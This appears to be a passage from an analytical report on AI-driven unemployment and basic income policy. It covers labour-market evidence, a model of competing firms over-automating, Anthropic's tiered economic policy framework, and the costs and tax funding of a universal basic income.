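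Anthropic's plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is similarly conditional, with different responses to unemployment of about 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. Basic income appears only in the response to the last, which "might include" it. At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance. American unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic released the plan, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. It has since fallen, so the United States has not reached even the mildest scenario. But because work can get worse without disappearing, Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

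*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as little as 10. Musk expects a "universal high income" and no poverty, so nobody will need to save. In these quotations, he assumes enormous output but does not explain how the money would reach people who own no part of the machines.

Capital ownership is very unequal. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If income shifts from wages to capital, inequality will rise unless governments act or ownership spreads. When a country depends on foreign AI companies, much of the income also goes abroad, so many governments could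 have little to distribute even if output were large enough to share worldwide.

Sam Altman, who helped fund the OpenResearch trial, has become less confident in cash payments. Knight reports that he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough. One problem with a fixed payment is that recipients would fall further behind as the economy grew. Altman now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people a stake in what AI produces.

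Knight also quotes Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, who argues that AI companies will need customers with enough money to buy what AI makes. That may give the industry a reason to support redistribution, but each company would pay the full cost of its own contribution and get back only a small part of the extra sales. Companies could also sell to one another and to wealthy owners, so total spending might not fall even as most people became poorer.

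### Forecasts that most people will find other work

Many forecasters expect AI to displace millions of workers without making most people unemployable. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million.

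Even this forecast involves a lot of hardship. Only about one in seven of those workers could change jobs with little or no retraining, and almost half would have no established route into a growing job. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, while roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Even if the number of new jobs matched the number lost, a laid-off office clerk might not qualify for any of them.

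Goldman Sachs has a similar central forecast. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, estimated in an October 2026 note that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs had put the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade. In August 2025 the displacement estimate was 6% to 7%, based on the same assumption that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15%.

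Fifteen million is roughly the number of Americans who were unemployed in late 2009, after the financial crisis. It is far short of a majority of the workforce, and narrower programmes such as unemployment insurance and retraining could in principle reach that many people. These forecasts are therefore a stronger argument for better help for displaced workers than for a payment to everyone. They are also based on the effects of earlier technologies and assume a limit to AI's effect on productivity. If AI becomes a substitute for nearly all human thinking, as Amodei considers possible, the forecasts will be much too low.

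### The labour market up to December 2026

Recent progress has made it more plausible that AI can replace most paid work. Amodei notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But replacing workers across the economy takes longer. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects outside areas such as coding and telemarketing as disappointing so far, probably because companies need time to adopt it and reorganise their work.

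Total employment shows no collapse in demand for labour. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate was 4.0%, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The rate understates the month's weakness because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 and that the share of adults working or looking for work slipped to 61.8%. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. CBS News linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

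Companies have blamed relatively few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after someone leaves, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Another firm's count of announced cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, a drop so large that it probably reflects changes in how companies explained their cuts as well as in what AI could do.

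Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. AI created this work, but it ends when the buildings are finished, and few people who lose jobs in fields such as graphic design could easily become electricians.

Slower hiring seems to matter more than layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. That estimate assumes the earlier growth would have continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers mention AI as a possible cause. Companies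 may also have hired too many office workers when interest rates were low.

The most detailed evidence is about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while employment in the other occupations has risen by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025.

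Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, so some of the evidence about AI's effect on jobs comes from an AI developer.

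The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in their sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues, according to Fortune (2026), that young people are struggling because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much. That could explain why young people are doing worse than older ones, but not why young people in occupations more exposed to AI are doing worse than other young people. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is probably one of the causes, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

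Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over are the worst affected. This delay harms workers, but it is very different from permanent exclusion from work.

Labour's share of income has also fallen, as the task model would predict if displacement were outpacing new tasks. Growiec and colleagues cite research finding that AI development lowers labour's share across European regions. However, the American labour share started falling around 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have also blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, as in the example above, where total wages rose from $600 to $650 while labour's share fell from 60% to 50%.

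Briggs found that companies tend to automate in recessions rather than at a steady pace, which weakens low unemployment as evidence that people are adapting. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never fully recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. The years after the next recession will therefore be a much better test of whether new tasks can absorb displaced workers.

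### Reasons that do not depend on jobs

Some people would support a basic income even if everyone who wanted a job could find one. Van Parijs argues that people are really free only if they have the means, as well as the legal right, to choose how to live. Someone with a secure income can refuse a degrading job, look after a parent or go back to college.

Another argument treats part of a country's wealth as a common inheritance. In 1797, Thomas Paine wrote in *Agrarian Justice* that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the rest of the population a rent. He proposed using this rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, extended the idea to knowledge and institutions in a reply to Van Parijs in *Boston Review*. He estimated that these inherited advantages produce at least 90%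 of income in rich societies. The same reasoning could apply to AI models, which learn from text that millions of people wrote.

Critics object that it is unfair for people who could work to live off the work of others. Van Parijs replies that a basic income can distribute the value of things that nobody alive earned, such as natural resources. Automation would strengthen that reply, since people living on what machines produce would take less from other people's labour. But this argument justifies paying out only what the shared resources yield, and the dividend from Alaska's oil fund has usually been far too little to live on.

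## Whether a basic income would work where paid work is scarce

If AI took over most paid work, a basic income would have to replace wages, whereas the payments in most trials so far have added to them. This difference affects which of the trials' findings would still apply. It also raises the question of whether governments should respond with cash or try to keep more people in work.

### What the pilots can predict

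A basic income in an economy with little paid work would differ from the pilots in four ways. Participants in the pilots could look for work in an ordinary labour market, and few of them had lost work to automation. They also knew that the payments would stop. Outside funders paid for most of the recent pilots, so nobody's taxes went up to fund them.

The AI Dividend, a small programme, pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, according to BIEN (2026), which objected to calling it a basic income. Its first $300,000 is enough for 25 people, and the organisers, one of which belongs to the Fund for Guaranteed Income according to Gizmodo, want the big AI companies to help pay for more. Even with 50 recipients and a control group of 50, any estimate of the effect on employment could be off by about 19 percentage points either way.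 The recipients also live in an economy where about 96% of the labour force has a job, so their experience is weak evidence about an economy where most people could not find one.

A fall in labour supply, the main worry of basic income's critics, would matter much less if employers didn't need the labour. Suppose 100 people want jobs and employers need only 80. If five people stop looking because they receive a payment, employers can still fill all 80 jobs, and the number of people who look for work but can't find it falls from 20 to 15. If the five instead quit jobs they already had, job seekers would replace them. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) likewise conclude that policymakers may not be very concerned about people working less if there are permanently too few jobs.

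This reasoning does not apply to every occupation. AI could leave too few jobs for office clerks while hospitals still struggled to hire nurses. A payment that led nurses to quit would then reduce care, even if many clerks were out of work.

The size of the payment would also matter far more. Vivalt and colleagues found that households in the OpenResearch trial lost about 28 cents of earnings for each extra dollar they received. A household with no earnings would keep the whole dollar, but it would have to live on the payment. Households in the trial started with about $29,900 a year on average. One that lost all of that and got the trial's $12,000 instead would be 60% poorer. The trial's early improvements in stress and food security came from extra money, so they cannot show how families would cope with such a loss.

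The finding that recipients rarely wasted the money probably carries over better, because there is no obvious reason why people without jobs would spend it less carefully. The hope that cash lets people hold out for better jobs looks weaker. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not find better jobs even when employers were hiring, and a basic income gives a worker little bargaining power if nobody else is offering a job.

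### Life without a job

If people will spend years or decades without paid work, how they fare without it matters more than how many working hours they give up. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who live without ordinary jobs, including unemployed people, retirees and financially dependent spouses.

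Unemployment harms mental health and life satisfaction. Some of the best evidence comes from factory closures and mass layoffs, where job losses have little to do with workers' own health or ability. Lost income explains only part of the harm, which grows the longer people are out of work. Day-to-day mood often holds up much better, so unemployed people may have reasonably pleasant days and still feel that their lives are going badly.

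Retirees also live without jobs, and those who chose to stop working are generally satisfied with their lives. Retirees do risk cognitive decline and perhaps a small loss of purpose. Dynan and colleagues describe a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) that followed people from unemployment into retirement. The long-term unemployed became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job reported little change. Chan and colleagues point out that this improvement can occur without any change in income or daily routine. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what society expects of a person of working age.

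A basic income might reduce that shame, because people would not have to tell an official that they are unemployed. If most people stopped working, the expectation to work might fade. But Chan and colleagues expect it to last for some time, especially if automation is uneven and people without jobs live among people who still have them. Early evidence on AI and jobs points to uneven effects. In the first years of a transition, a payment could protect people from poverty without making them feel much less excluded.

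Work can also have value beyond the pay. In a refugee camp experiment cited by Dynan and colleagues, Hussam and colleagues (2022) compared people who got a job with people who got only cash. The job improved wellbeing more, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. A refugee camp offers people few other ways to fill the day, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Most lottery winners also keep working, even after large wins, although they can choose jobs they like.

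Volunteering, hobbies and civic roles can provide some of what people get from a job. The OpenResearch trial offers little evidence that cash alone leads people to take these up. Recipients freed only about an hour and a half a week and spent most of it on leisure. People with 40 free hours a week might use them very differently.

Chan and colleagues call purely financial measures such as a UBI "valuable but highly insufficient". The evidence supports this for people who lose a job and want another, but it is less clear for people who would be glad to stop working. The studies count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job, and a basic income would let some of them stop looking. Retirees are older and have usually finished a full career, so a 25-year-old who has never had a job may not adapt to life without work as well as they do.

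People who live on a payment depend on whoever provides it. Chan and colleagues report that financially dependent spouses can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship and are vulnerable if the support ends. Recipients in Ontario's basic income pilot faced a similar risk, and lost their payments when a new government cancelled it. A cancellation would be much more serious for people with no prospect of a wage.

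### Why competing firms may automate too much

A basic income helps people after they lose work, but a government may also want to influence how many people lose it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits as well as workers' incomes. Laid-off workers spend less, but the firm that laid them off loses only a small part of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

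The model has several identical firms that sell to the same customers. The values below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 5 |
| L | Tasks in each firm, each done by one worker at the start | Any number |
| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | To be found |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having a machine do a task | 0.3 |
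| s = w − c | Saving from automating a task | 0.7 |
| k | How quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on these firms' goods | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that laid-off workers recover from new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales that the firms together lose per automated task | 0.35 |
| A | Spending on these goods that does not depend on the firms' wages | Any number |

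Total spending on the firms' goods is

D = A + λwLN − ℓL(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N)

The term λwLN is what workers would spend if no firm automated, and the last term is what the firms lose through layoffs. All the firms produce the same amount, so each receives D ÷ N.

When a firm automates one more task, it saves s. The firms together lose sales of ℓ, but the firm that made the decision loses only ℓ/N. It also has to fit the machine into its work. This costs (k/2)Lα² in total, so the next task costs kα. The effect on the firm's own profit is

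s − ℓ/N − kα

The firm keeps automating until this reaches zero, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.7 − 0.07)/1 = 0.63

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales, ℓ, instead of a fifth of it:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 0.35

When firms decide separately how much to automate, they automate 63% of their tasks, although all of them would make more money if they jointly chose 35%. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by 0.061 per task under the joint choice but by only 0.022 under separate choices. Workers' total income, including what laid-off workers recover, falls to 76% of its starting level under the joint choice and to 56% under separate choices.

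An agreement to automate only 35% of tasks would be hard to keep. If four firms kept to it and the fifth automated 63% of its tasks, the fifth firm's gain would rise from 0.061 to 0.100 per task. Each firm therefore does best by automating 63%, whatever the others do.

A UBI would not change that choice. Everyone gets the payment whether or not they have lost a job, so in the model it adds to A. Each firm receives a fifth of the extra spending however many workers it lays off. The formula for α does not include A, so the firms still automate 63% of their tasks. A tax on profits would not change the choice either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation.

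A tax on each automated task does change it. With a tax of τ per task, a firm automates (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. The tax that leads firms to the joint choice is equal to the sales each firm costs its rivals:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28

The firms then automate 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35 of their tasks.

A UBI could still support people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard it as a complement to the tax, since it raises living standards while the tax discourages excessive layoffs, and they say they are not judging every UBI design. But their result counts against the idea that companies will stop over-automating once the government gives their customers money.

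Payments that go only to displaced workers have a different effect, because they replace lost wages and so raise η. If wage insurance raised η from 0.3 to 0.6, ℓ would fall to 0.2. Firms would then automate 66% of tasks if they decided separately and 50% if they decided jointly, so the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16. Firms would automate slightly more than before, but each layoff would reduce their sales by less.

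### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, but layoffs might push wages down and make firms less inclined to replace workers with machines. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 44% of tasks if each decided alone and 22% if they decided together. That 22-point gap is a little smaller than in the basic model, but each firm would still ignore four fifths of the sales it costs the group. Firms would stop automating altogether only if the wage fell to about 0.32, barely more than the cost of the machine, which would leave people employed but on very low pay.

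The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. If they spent half, firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. That is still 23 points above the 35% that firms would choose jointly in either case.

Other changes make the problem worse. If a UBI raised profits and so attracted new firms, each firm would bear an even smaller share of the lost sales. With ten firms, the gap would be 31.5 points. More productive AI also widens the gap, because each firm produces more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. A tax of 0.28 would then be too low. But higher output also makes goods cheaper, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare omits this benefit to consumers.

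The argument is weakest in moving from one group of firms to the whole economy. When a firm replaces a worker who earns 1 with a machine that costs 0.3, the 0.3 goes to an AI supplier and the other 0.7 becomes profit, before integration costs. The recipients may spend that money on other goods or invest it in data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the problem would be larger with many industries, because laid-off workers would cut their spending on all of them. This is plausible only if the recipients save much of the money and investment does not make up the difference. Dynan and colleagues consider a lasting shortage of demand a real risk when income shifts to wealthy people with high saving rates, but do not estimate its size.

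Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses a model in which prices adjust until everything produced is sold, so firms cannot run short of customers. Automation can still reduce household consumption in this model when it mainly displaces low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move up, wears out existing equipment faster and enriches a small group of owners. If productivity gains are larger, displacement is lower and ownership is wider, consumption rises. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two outcomes. Bayraktar chose several important values instead of estimating them and describes the bad case as a stress test, so the result is more useful for showing which factors matter than for forecasting.

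Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a good reason to consider an automation tax in competitive industries, but not a reliable estimate of what the rate should be. Falling profits in industries where many competing firms are laying people off would be the clearest sign that they are right. They accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this. If only one country introduced the tax, it could also drive the automated work abroad.

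### A payment that keeps up with growth

A basic income that was generous when it began could become very small relative to other incomes if AI made the economy grow quickly. Suppose a payment starts at 15% of average income and then rises only with prices. After 30 years, it would be about 8% of average income if average income grew by 2% a year after inflation, and less than 1% if it grew by 10%. People living on the payment could still buy the same goods, but they would fall far behind everyone with other income and might be unable to afford things in limited supply, such as homes in good locations.

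Growiec and colleagues therefore discuss linking the payment to total output or to capital. The two links would give similar results while capital's share of income stayed the same. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income and the payments take up 10% of all income, or 25% of capital income. If capital's share rose to 90%, payments linked to output would still take up 10% of all income, while payments linked to capital income would take up 22.5% (25% of 90%).

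Linking payments to wages, as some existing programmes do, would have the opposite effect if labour's share of income collapsed. Dynan and colleagues note that under American law, Social Security benefits for new retirees rise with wages. If nearly all the growth went to capital, those benefits would barely rise.

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a UBI funded by a tax on capital can spread income as widely as universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. But a UBI leaves the same few people owning the capital, and they would have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for slower increases in the payment. Universal basic capital would grow automatically with the capital stock, although Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon concentrate again.

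Their model concerns inequality and does not show whether any particular payment would be enough to live on. Linking payments to capital income would also be risky, because profits and investment income can fall sharply in a crash and people with no wages could not easily absorb a cut. A guaranteed minimum would protect them, but the government would have to fund it when its revenue was lowest.

### Narrower forms of support

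Governments can support people who lose work in several ways that don't involve paying everyone. How well these compare with a basic income depends mainly on whether people can find another job.

| Policy | Who gets support | What it offers someone who never finds another job | Main weakness if work is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | People who lose a covered job | Payments until the extension ends | Leaves out many gig workers and people who have never had a job |
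| Wage insurance | People who take a lower-paid job | Nothing | Requires another job |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who accepts a public job | A wage and a job | Useful jobs may be hard to create quickly |
| Capital accounts | People with an account | Whatever the investments have earned | Takes decades to build up |
| Basic income | Everyone | Payments with no end date | Replaces little of a high wage and provides no work |

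Unemployment insurance already covers laid-off workers without requiring proof that AI caused the layoff. In the United States it typically pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone who earned $60,000 a year would get about $15,000 in total if the cap did not apply. A basic income of $1,000 a month would take 15 months to pay as much. Insurance therefore pays a laid-off worker much more during a short spell of unemployment, but the basic income eventually pays more if the spell is long.

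Extending the insurance would help people who need longer to retrain. Economists have usually worried that longer benefits make finding a job less urgent, and Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder as their benefits run out. Anthropic (2026) cites research from the years after 2008 and from the pandemic which found that extensions did little to discourage job search. The two findings are consistent if search matters less when there are few vacancies. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), whom Dynan and colleagues also cite, accordingly concluded that benefits should be higher when jobs are scarce.

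Wage insurance is meant for people who find work at lower pay, so even a generous version would give nothing to people who found no job. An American programme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade used to pay those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year, subject to the programme's limits. The programme has lapsed for people who lost their jobs after June 2022. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligibility raised employment and earnings in the short run, but Anthropic notes that evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

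A job guarantee deals more directly with the loss of status and routine than a basic income does. Dynan and colleagues describe a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a future where robots did almost every job would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a public job programme, 31% chose a universal monthly payment, and many others were unsure.

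In the 1930s, two public jobs programmes in the United States, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people when the labour force was about 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment, so Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would be a better source of jobs. Many people will need care that they cannot afford, and some kinds of care require little training. But caring for a frail person is demanding, and the care could be poor if a government assigned people to the work mainly to keep them busy.

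The Gulf states are a more recent example of large-scale public employment. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can support high wellbeing but can also make people unwilling to accept ordinary private wages. That unwillingness is a serious problem while private employers need workers, but a much smaller one if they no longer do.

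Governments could also divide the remaining work among more people. If seven people each cut their week from 40 hours to 35, they would free up enough hours for an eighth person to work a 35-hour week. This works only if the eighth person can do the same job. Dynan and colleagues also suggest an earlier pension age. The German study gives some support to this, since long-unemployed people felt better once they counted as retired.

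Capital accounts are meant to give people investments before they need the income. At a yearly return of 4%, a person would need $300,000 to receive $12,000 a year without using up the savings. An account that started with $1,000 and grew by 7% a year would hold about $3,900 after 20 years. For accounts to replace wages, governments would have to put in far more than $1,000 per person or start decades ahead. Dynan and colleagues add that people who can withdraw the money freely may make bad investment decisions, while strict controls make the account feel less like something they own.

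Public ownership might be more secure than payments that depend on taxes. Dynan and colleagues point out that a narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, while selling a public stake would face more political and legal obstacles. This advantage would matter most if AI made a small group of owners much richer and therefore more powerful.

### Anthropic's order of responses

Governments can use more than one of these policies. In its *Economic Policy Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic proposes a sequence for the United States based mainly on the unemployment rate.

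| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would get cash |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff | People who take a lower-paid job |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that begins automatically, help for the worst-hit industries | People who lose jobs, those whose insurance has run out, and new workers who cannot find a job |
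| Above historical peaks | Longer and wider income support, new taxes, more public investment in care and similar work | A large share of the workforce, possibly everyone through a UBI |

Capital accounts come first because they need time to grow, although Anthropic accepts that they would not help people who lose jobs soon. It wants the accounts to cover all working-age adults eventually, starting with young people and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Existing American accounts for children can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies as well. People would then benefit directly if those companies did well, but the accounts would lose value if an AI boom ended badly.

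Unemployment insurance would gradually become something like a basic income. It pays more to people who used to earn more, which makes sense when they are likely to return to similar work. Anthropic argues that this becomes harder to justify after years without a job, so benefits should slowly converge on a common amount. If two laid-off workers received $2,500 and $1,500 a month at first, and both eventually received $1,600, their payment would then resemble a guaranteed income. It would become a UBI only if people with jobs received it too.

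Anthropic does not commit to that last step. The other options it lists for the highest level of unemployment include public wealth funds, shared ownership of AI companies and much larger capital accounts. According to Gizmodo, Amodei has called UBI "better than nothing" but would prefer a society in which everyone can contribute.

Some early measures, such as tax credits for firms that keep their staff, could become obstacles later. These credits are useful if demand for workers will recover, but otherwise they tie people's income to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects to phase out some of the early measures, but it may take years to find out whether a rise in unemployment is temporary.

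At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to slow the pace at which firms replace workers. It says these must apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give much the same reason for a tax on automation. An earlier list of ideas from Anthropic, not necessarily its own positions, included such taxes for a scenario with moderate job losses. Its 2026 framework mentions levies on AI use only as a possible source of revenue at the highest level of unemployment. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is right, that would be too late to prevent much of the excessive automation.

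The framework also leaves a wide gap between its second and third levels. The highest American unemployment rate of the 20th century was 25%, in 1933, according to Gizmodo. A rate of 15% that lasted for years would be far worse than an ordinary recession but below that peak, so on a literal reading the government would still be relying on measures designed for 10%.

The unemployment rate can also miss people who have given up looking for work. In a town with 600 people in jobs and 30 looking for one, the rate is 4.8%. If 50 workers lose their jobs, the rate rises to 12.7% if they all look for work, but only to 5.2% if they all give up. A basic income could make this problem worse by allowing more people to stop searching.

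Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which major permanent job losses leave 6% fewer people working than there would otherwise have been. Unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, because many people leave the labour force. The unemployment rate was 4.3% when Anthropic released its framework, so this rise would bring it to 6.3%, well below the framework's second level. Anthropic sets no thresholds for the other signs it wants governments to watch, such as wages. A government that relied on the unemployment rate alone could still be offering wage insurance to people who had no prospect of another job.

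## What a basic income costs and who would pay for it

A payment to everyone comes last in Anthropic's sequence, and it would cost far more than the other measures. The United States has about 265 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. In the 2025 fiscal year, the federal government spent about $7 trillion and collected about $5.2 trillion, so the payment would equal about 60% of federal revenue. Paying half as much for each of the country's roughly 73 million children would add about $0.4 trillion.

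### Gross cost, net cost and the tax rate

The $3.2 trillion is the gross cost. Many people would pay much of their $12,000 back in tax, so supporters often prefer to cite the net cost, meaning the money that moves from some people to others.

Suppose a new flat tax on income covers the whole payment. Americans report roughly $16 trillion of income a year on their tax returns, or about $60,000 per adult. The rate would be

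tax rate = payment ÷ average income = $12,000 ÷ $60,000 = 20%

This comes on top of existing taxes. Someone with the average income would pay $12,000 and get $12,000 back. If 70% of adults had an average income of $25,000 and the other 30% averaged about $142,000, people in the larger group would gain $7,000 each on average, and people in the smaller group would lose about $16,300. About $1.3 trillion would move from the smaller group to the larger, and the other $1.9 trillion would go back to the people who had paid it.

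The $1.3 trillion is the better measure of how much poorer the people who pay for the scheme would be. It is a poor guide to incentives to work, because the extra 20% applies to everyone's earnings, including those of people who gain overall. A worker who now pays 12% in federal income tax and 7.65% in payroll tax would lose about 40 cents of each extra dollar. If people responded by earning less, the rate would have to rise further. Golosov, Graber and colleagues estimated from American lottery winners that it would need to be about 10% higher, or 22% instead of 20%. Exempting a quarter of all income would also raise the rate, to about 27% even if behaviour didn't change.

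### What poor households would lose

Some supporters want a UBI to replace existing benefits, which would save money and simplify the system. But American programmes aimed at poor people cost far less than the UBI would. Food stamps, the Earned Income Tax Credit and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, together cost very roughly $230 billion a year, so abolishing all three would pay for about 7% of the UBI.

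A UBI of $12,000 per adult that replaced cash benefits and food stamps, funded by a new 20% tax on earnings, would hurt many of the people who most need help. A single parent of two who earns $20,000 and receives a $7,000 tax credit and $6,000 in food stamps would lose $13,000 in benefits, receive $12,000 and pay $4,000 in new tax, ending up $5,000 worse off. A childless couple who earn $60,000 and get no benefits would receive $24,000 and pay $12,000, ending up $12,000 better off. A disabled person on the full federal rate of Supplemental Security Income, $994 a month in 2026, would gain $6 a month and lose any food stamps.

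Social Security is much larger, at about $1.6 trillion a year, but it pays the average retired worker about $2,070 a month. Replacing that with $1,000 a month would cut the income of tens of millions of pensioners by half or more. Hoynes and Rothstein concluded that replacing anti-poverty programmes with a UBI would be highly regressive unless the government added a lot of money.

Economists can test such a swap with a microsimulation, which applies new tax and benefit rules to survey records of real households and calculates who gains and who loses. James Browne and Herwig Immervoll (2017) did this for Finland, France, Italy and Britain in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*. They removed most working-age benefits and tax-free allowances and shared the proceeds equally. In Britain, that paid for only about £230 a month, around a third of the poverty line for a person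 living alone. Poverty rose because much of the old spending had gone to people with low incomes. The simulation assumed that nobody changed how much they worked, but this doesn't affect the main problem, which is that spreading the same money over many more people leaves less for those who relied on it most.

### Six things a government could tax

Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment to everyone does not by itself change the dollar gap between a rich person and a poor one. How far a UBI narrows that gap depends on the taxes that fund it.

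| Tax on | Who bears most of it | How people avoid it | Revenue if wages shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | Mostly workers | Hide earnings, work less, take pay in lightly taxed forms | Falls, unless capital income faces the same rate |
| Consumption | Everyone who buys things, including UBI recipients | Undeclared sales, shopping abroad | Holds up as long as total spending does |
| Corporate profits | Shareholders, and workers to some extent | Move profits to low-tax countries | Rises if profits replace wages |
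| Capital gains | People who own shares and property | Put off selling | Probably rises, but swings with markets |
| Compute or tokens | AI companies and their customers | Run models abroad, shift charges to untaxed services | Rises at first, and a token tax may later fade |
| Automated labour | Firms that automate, and their customers | Relabel tasks, start new firms with few staff | Rises, unless the tax slows automation |

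The last column matters because a UBI is supposed to help when wages collapse. Suppose national income is $100 and labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. A 20% tax on wages would then raise $6 instead of $12, while a 20% tax on capital income would raise $14 instead of $8. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, accordingly suggested relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes the paper as calling for corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and for "taxes related to automated labor".

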